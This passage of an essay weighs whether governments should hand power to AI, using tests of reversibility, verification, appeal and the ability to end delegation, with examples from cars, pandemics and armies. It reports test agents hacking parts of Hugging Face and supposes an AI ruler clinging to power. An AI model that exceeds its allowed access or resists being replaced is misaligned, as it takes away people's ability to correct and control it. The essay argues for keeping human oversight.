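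Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a car but much less clear in a finance ministry. Suppose one AI system forecasts tax revenue, another drafts the budget, and a third estimates the cost of each amendment for legislators. Each does a task, and parliament still votes. But if no official can check the figures without using the same systems, parliament controls very little. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand the finance and politics that govern them. A country could reach that point one task at a time, without ever deciding to. A ministry could guard against it by having its staff write a rival budget every few years without AI.

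### Is there another plan?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks that Amodei's denial matches his public record. But he also thinks that every alternative to handover that he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. In his view, most AI companies know that people don't want handover, have nothing better to offer, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will find a solution later.

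Competition is the main reason to fear that he is right. A company whose managers review every decision may lose its customers to one that lets AI act at once. An army whose general insists on approving each shot may lose to one that doesn't wait. Each might prefer to keep people in charge but still hand decisions to AI for fear that its rivals will.

But handing power to an AI doesn't end this competition. If the United States gave its government to an AI, China would still have powerful AI of its own, and each system would be under pressure to remove whatever slowed it down. Only a single AI ruling the whole world or an agreement between states could stop the race, and states that could make and verify such an agreement could also use it to limit AI. If all the options left after superintelligence is built are bad, people need to choose before then, so Mowshowitz's argument supports a public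 decision on whether to build it much better than it supports handing over power afterwards.

### Would an AI ruler be an autocrat?

We can check Amodei's "word for word" against the usual complaints about autocrats, which are that they serve themselves, rule on bad information, can't be voted out and never asked for consent. Only some of these complaints would apply to an aligned AI.

An AI that decided better than voters might well lack a dictator's selfish motives. A dictator has cronies to reward and fears prison if he loses power, while such an AI would have no wealth to build or family to promote. But its makers might have interests of their own. *AI #191*, one of Mowshowitz's newsletters, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's warning that powerful people will press AI companies to slant any system in charge of something important. A ruler with good intentions also has a reason to cling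 to power if she expects her successor to do harm. And current systems are nowhere near that standard. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson.

Bad information would be a smaller problem for an AI than for a dictator. Mao's officials hid the famine partly because reporting it was dangerous. An AI that never punished anyone for bad news would hear more of it, and it could read every hospital's records on the day the staff wrote them. People would still have reasons to mislead it. For example, a town that wants a new hospital will exaggerate its waiting list. Data also couldn't settle how much tax the town ought to pay for the hospital, so the AI would have to ask people and decide whose answers counted.

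Voters could dismiss the AI president, but nobody could dismiss the "God". That difference matters even if the AI starts out excellent. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance each year of developing a serious fault, through an update, tampering or an unforeseen situation. People should expect about five bad years in a century if they can replace a faulty system within five years, and about 37 if they can't replace it at all. Without replacement, the next century would be much worse. Alexander's warning about dictators applies here too, because a permanent AI ruler has to stay good every year.

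He could reply that a well-designed AI would be far more stable than that. If the yearly risk were one in 10,000, people could expect only about half a bad year in the first century. But by a standard rule of thumb, testers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a fault to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is that low. Running 30,000 copies for a year wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because copies tend to fail together.

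Consent is the most difficult of the four. An AI could win an election, which most autocrats don't risk. Handing power to an AI could also appeal to people who care about equality. Kolodny objects to being subordinate to other people, and under an AI that nobody controlled, no human would rank above any other. A billionaire and a cleaner would both have no influence over the government. This would be a strange kind of equality, though, because neither could change a law they both hated, and if the AI judged their claims wrongly, they could only ask it to reconsider.

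Amodei's claim therefore holds for the strongest proposal but is too broad for the weaker ones. If an AI takes power that nobody can take back, its competence doesn't make its rule rightful, just as expertise doesn't entitle a person to be the boss. If voters elect an AI for four years and can dismiss it, the case against autocracy mostly doesn't apply, and the remaining worries are who trains it and whether it will give up power.

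### A car, an epidemic and an army

People already delegate decisions to machines, so it is more useful to ask when they should than whether they should. Four tests cover most of what can go wrong: whether people can undo a mistake, whether testers can verify that the system is reliable, whether anyone the system affects can appeal to a person who can overrule it, and whether the public can end the delegation.

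In *Society Is Not Software*, Brad Littlejohn gives a conservative reason to begin with reversibility. AI companies release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next version. He argues that a society is easier to break than to repair, so whoever wants to transform it should bear the burden of proof.

| | Self-driving car | Pandemic response | Control of an army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo a mistake? | Not a death, but each crash harms few people | Shops can reopen, but deaths and lost schooling are permanent | Rarely |
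| Can testers verify its reliability? | Yes, over hundreds of millions of miles | Its forecasts, but not a whole response | Only in exercises and small engagements |
| Can the people affected appeal? | Yes, in court after a crash | Yes, if a reviewer answers within days | Not the people it kills |
| Can the public end the arrangement? | Yes, by suspending a permit | Yes, if its orders expire | Only if the army obeys |

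According to Mills, supporters of handing decisions to AI like the example of the car, since it would make sense for people to drive much less once statistics showed that machines were safer. A large fleet could drive enough miles in a few years to test this. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident for every 100 million miles, so a fleet that covered 300 million miles without one would very probably be safer. Regulators can also withdraw permission, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after one of the company's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023.

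Driving is also an easy case because everyone agrees on what the car should do. The passenger chooses the destination, and nobody wants to crash. Governments spend much of their time deciding which goals to pursue, so a good driving record is weak evidence for letting AI run a country.

In a pandemic, officials can check every week whether an AI predicted hospital admissions correctly, and they could let a proven system send ventilators where it expects the next shortage. Nobody could verify its judgement about a whole pandemic in the same way, because there have been only a handful in the past century and each was different. Closing schools also harms children's education to protect older people's lives, and no forecast can settle whether that is right. A legislature could let the AI impose measures it has approved in advance as soon as infections pass a set level, and make them lapse after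 two weeks unless elected members renew them. Someone who wanted an exception to visit a dying parent would need a human to review the request the same day.

That reviewer should be able to disagree with the AI even though the AI is usually right. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about juries in *AI #191*. He thinks judges are already better than juries at getting the facts right, and that juries exist to prevent abuses and soften an overly strict reading of the law. He would let jurors question an AI but leave the verdict to them, so that any departure from its advice would be deliberate.

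Command of the army fails nearly every test. Ball told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that autonomous lethal weapons can identify, track and kill people with no human intervention. Exercises can't fully verify such a system, because a real enemy studies it and tries to fool it. Even narrow automation has killed the wrong people. In Iraq in 2003, heavily automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. It can still make sense to let a ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, since the crew has only seconds to react and can switch the guns off. But whoever commands the whole army can stop everyone else from taking that command back.

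This doesn't answer Alexander's worry about a president with a robot army. His weakest proposal contains a partial answer, if developers separate the power to refuse from the power to act. Elected officials would give the orders, and the robots would be built to refuse a few kinds, such as orders to fire on a legislature or patrol polling stations. Congress, the Supreme Court and a majority of state governors could each hold a code that halts military operations inside the country but can't start any. A plotter would have to corrupt all three, and one corrupt governor couldn't block the country's defence against an invasion. The robots would still have to recognise a forbidden order, so some authority would move to AI, though much less than if AI were in command.

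### Can people vote to give up voting?

Suppose 70 per cent of voters, well informed and free from pressure, chose to make an AI their permanent ruler. It would be odd to call that choice undemocratic, since majorities often make decisions that are hard to reverse. In 1948, 52 per cent of Newfoundland's voters chose to join Canada, and they couldn't easily have left the next year.

But Newfoundlanders got votes in Canada in exchange. If 70 per cent of voters chose a permanent AI ruler, the other 30 per cent would lose their vote and get none anywhere else. If Christiano is right, a majority has no authority to take away a minority's vote. Even a unanimous vote wouldn't solve the problem, because after about eighty years nearly everyone living under the AI would have had no say in the decision. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person who sells himself into slavery uses his freedom to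 destroy it, so the principle of freedom can't justify the sale. A permanent handover is harder to defend than Mill's case, because voters would also be giving up their grandchildren's freedom.

A democratic vote could produce an undemocratic result, and the vote would lose its authority as the voters died.

Newfoundland is a rare example of an elected government giving up power to administrators and the people later getting it back. In 1933, when the island was close to bankruptcy, its legislature agreed to replace itself with a commission appointed by Britain. The prime minister had promised to consult the voters first and didn't. The commission governed for fifteen years and held no general election. Newfoundlanders got their vote back because Britain, which had voters of its own, decided to return it. An AI at the top of a state would have nobody above it who could return the vote.

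An expiry date isn't enough by itself. In March 1933, the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, and there were stormtroopers in the building. The law was due to lapse after four years, but by 1937 the Nazis were the only party left in parliament, and they renewed it.

The best reply on Alexander's side is that refusing to hand power to an AI may also be irreversible. If the real alternative were a human dictator with a robot army, a voter could reasonably prefer a kind AI. But she would be choosing the lesser evil under duress, which would not give the AI a right to rule. She would also have good reason to ask the companies that offered her the choice why they had left her only those two options.

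A temporary delegation avoids most of this, but only if people keep the means to end it. A city that lets an AI run its budget would need officials who still know how to write one, records they can read without the system, and a police force that doesn't take orders from it. The city could test this by switching the AI off for a month every year. If it couldn't get through the month, the council should take back some of the work before voting to renew the delegation.
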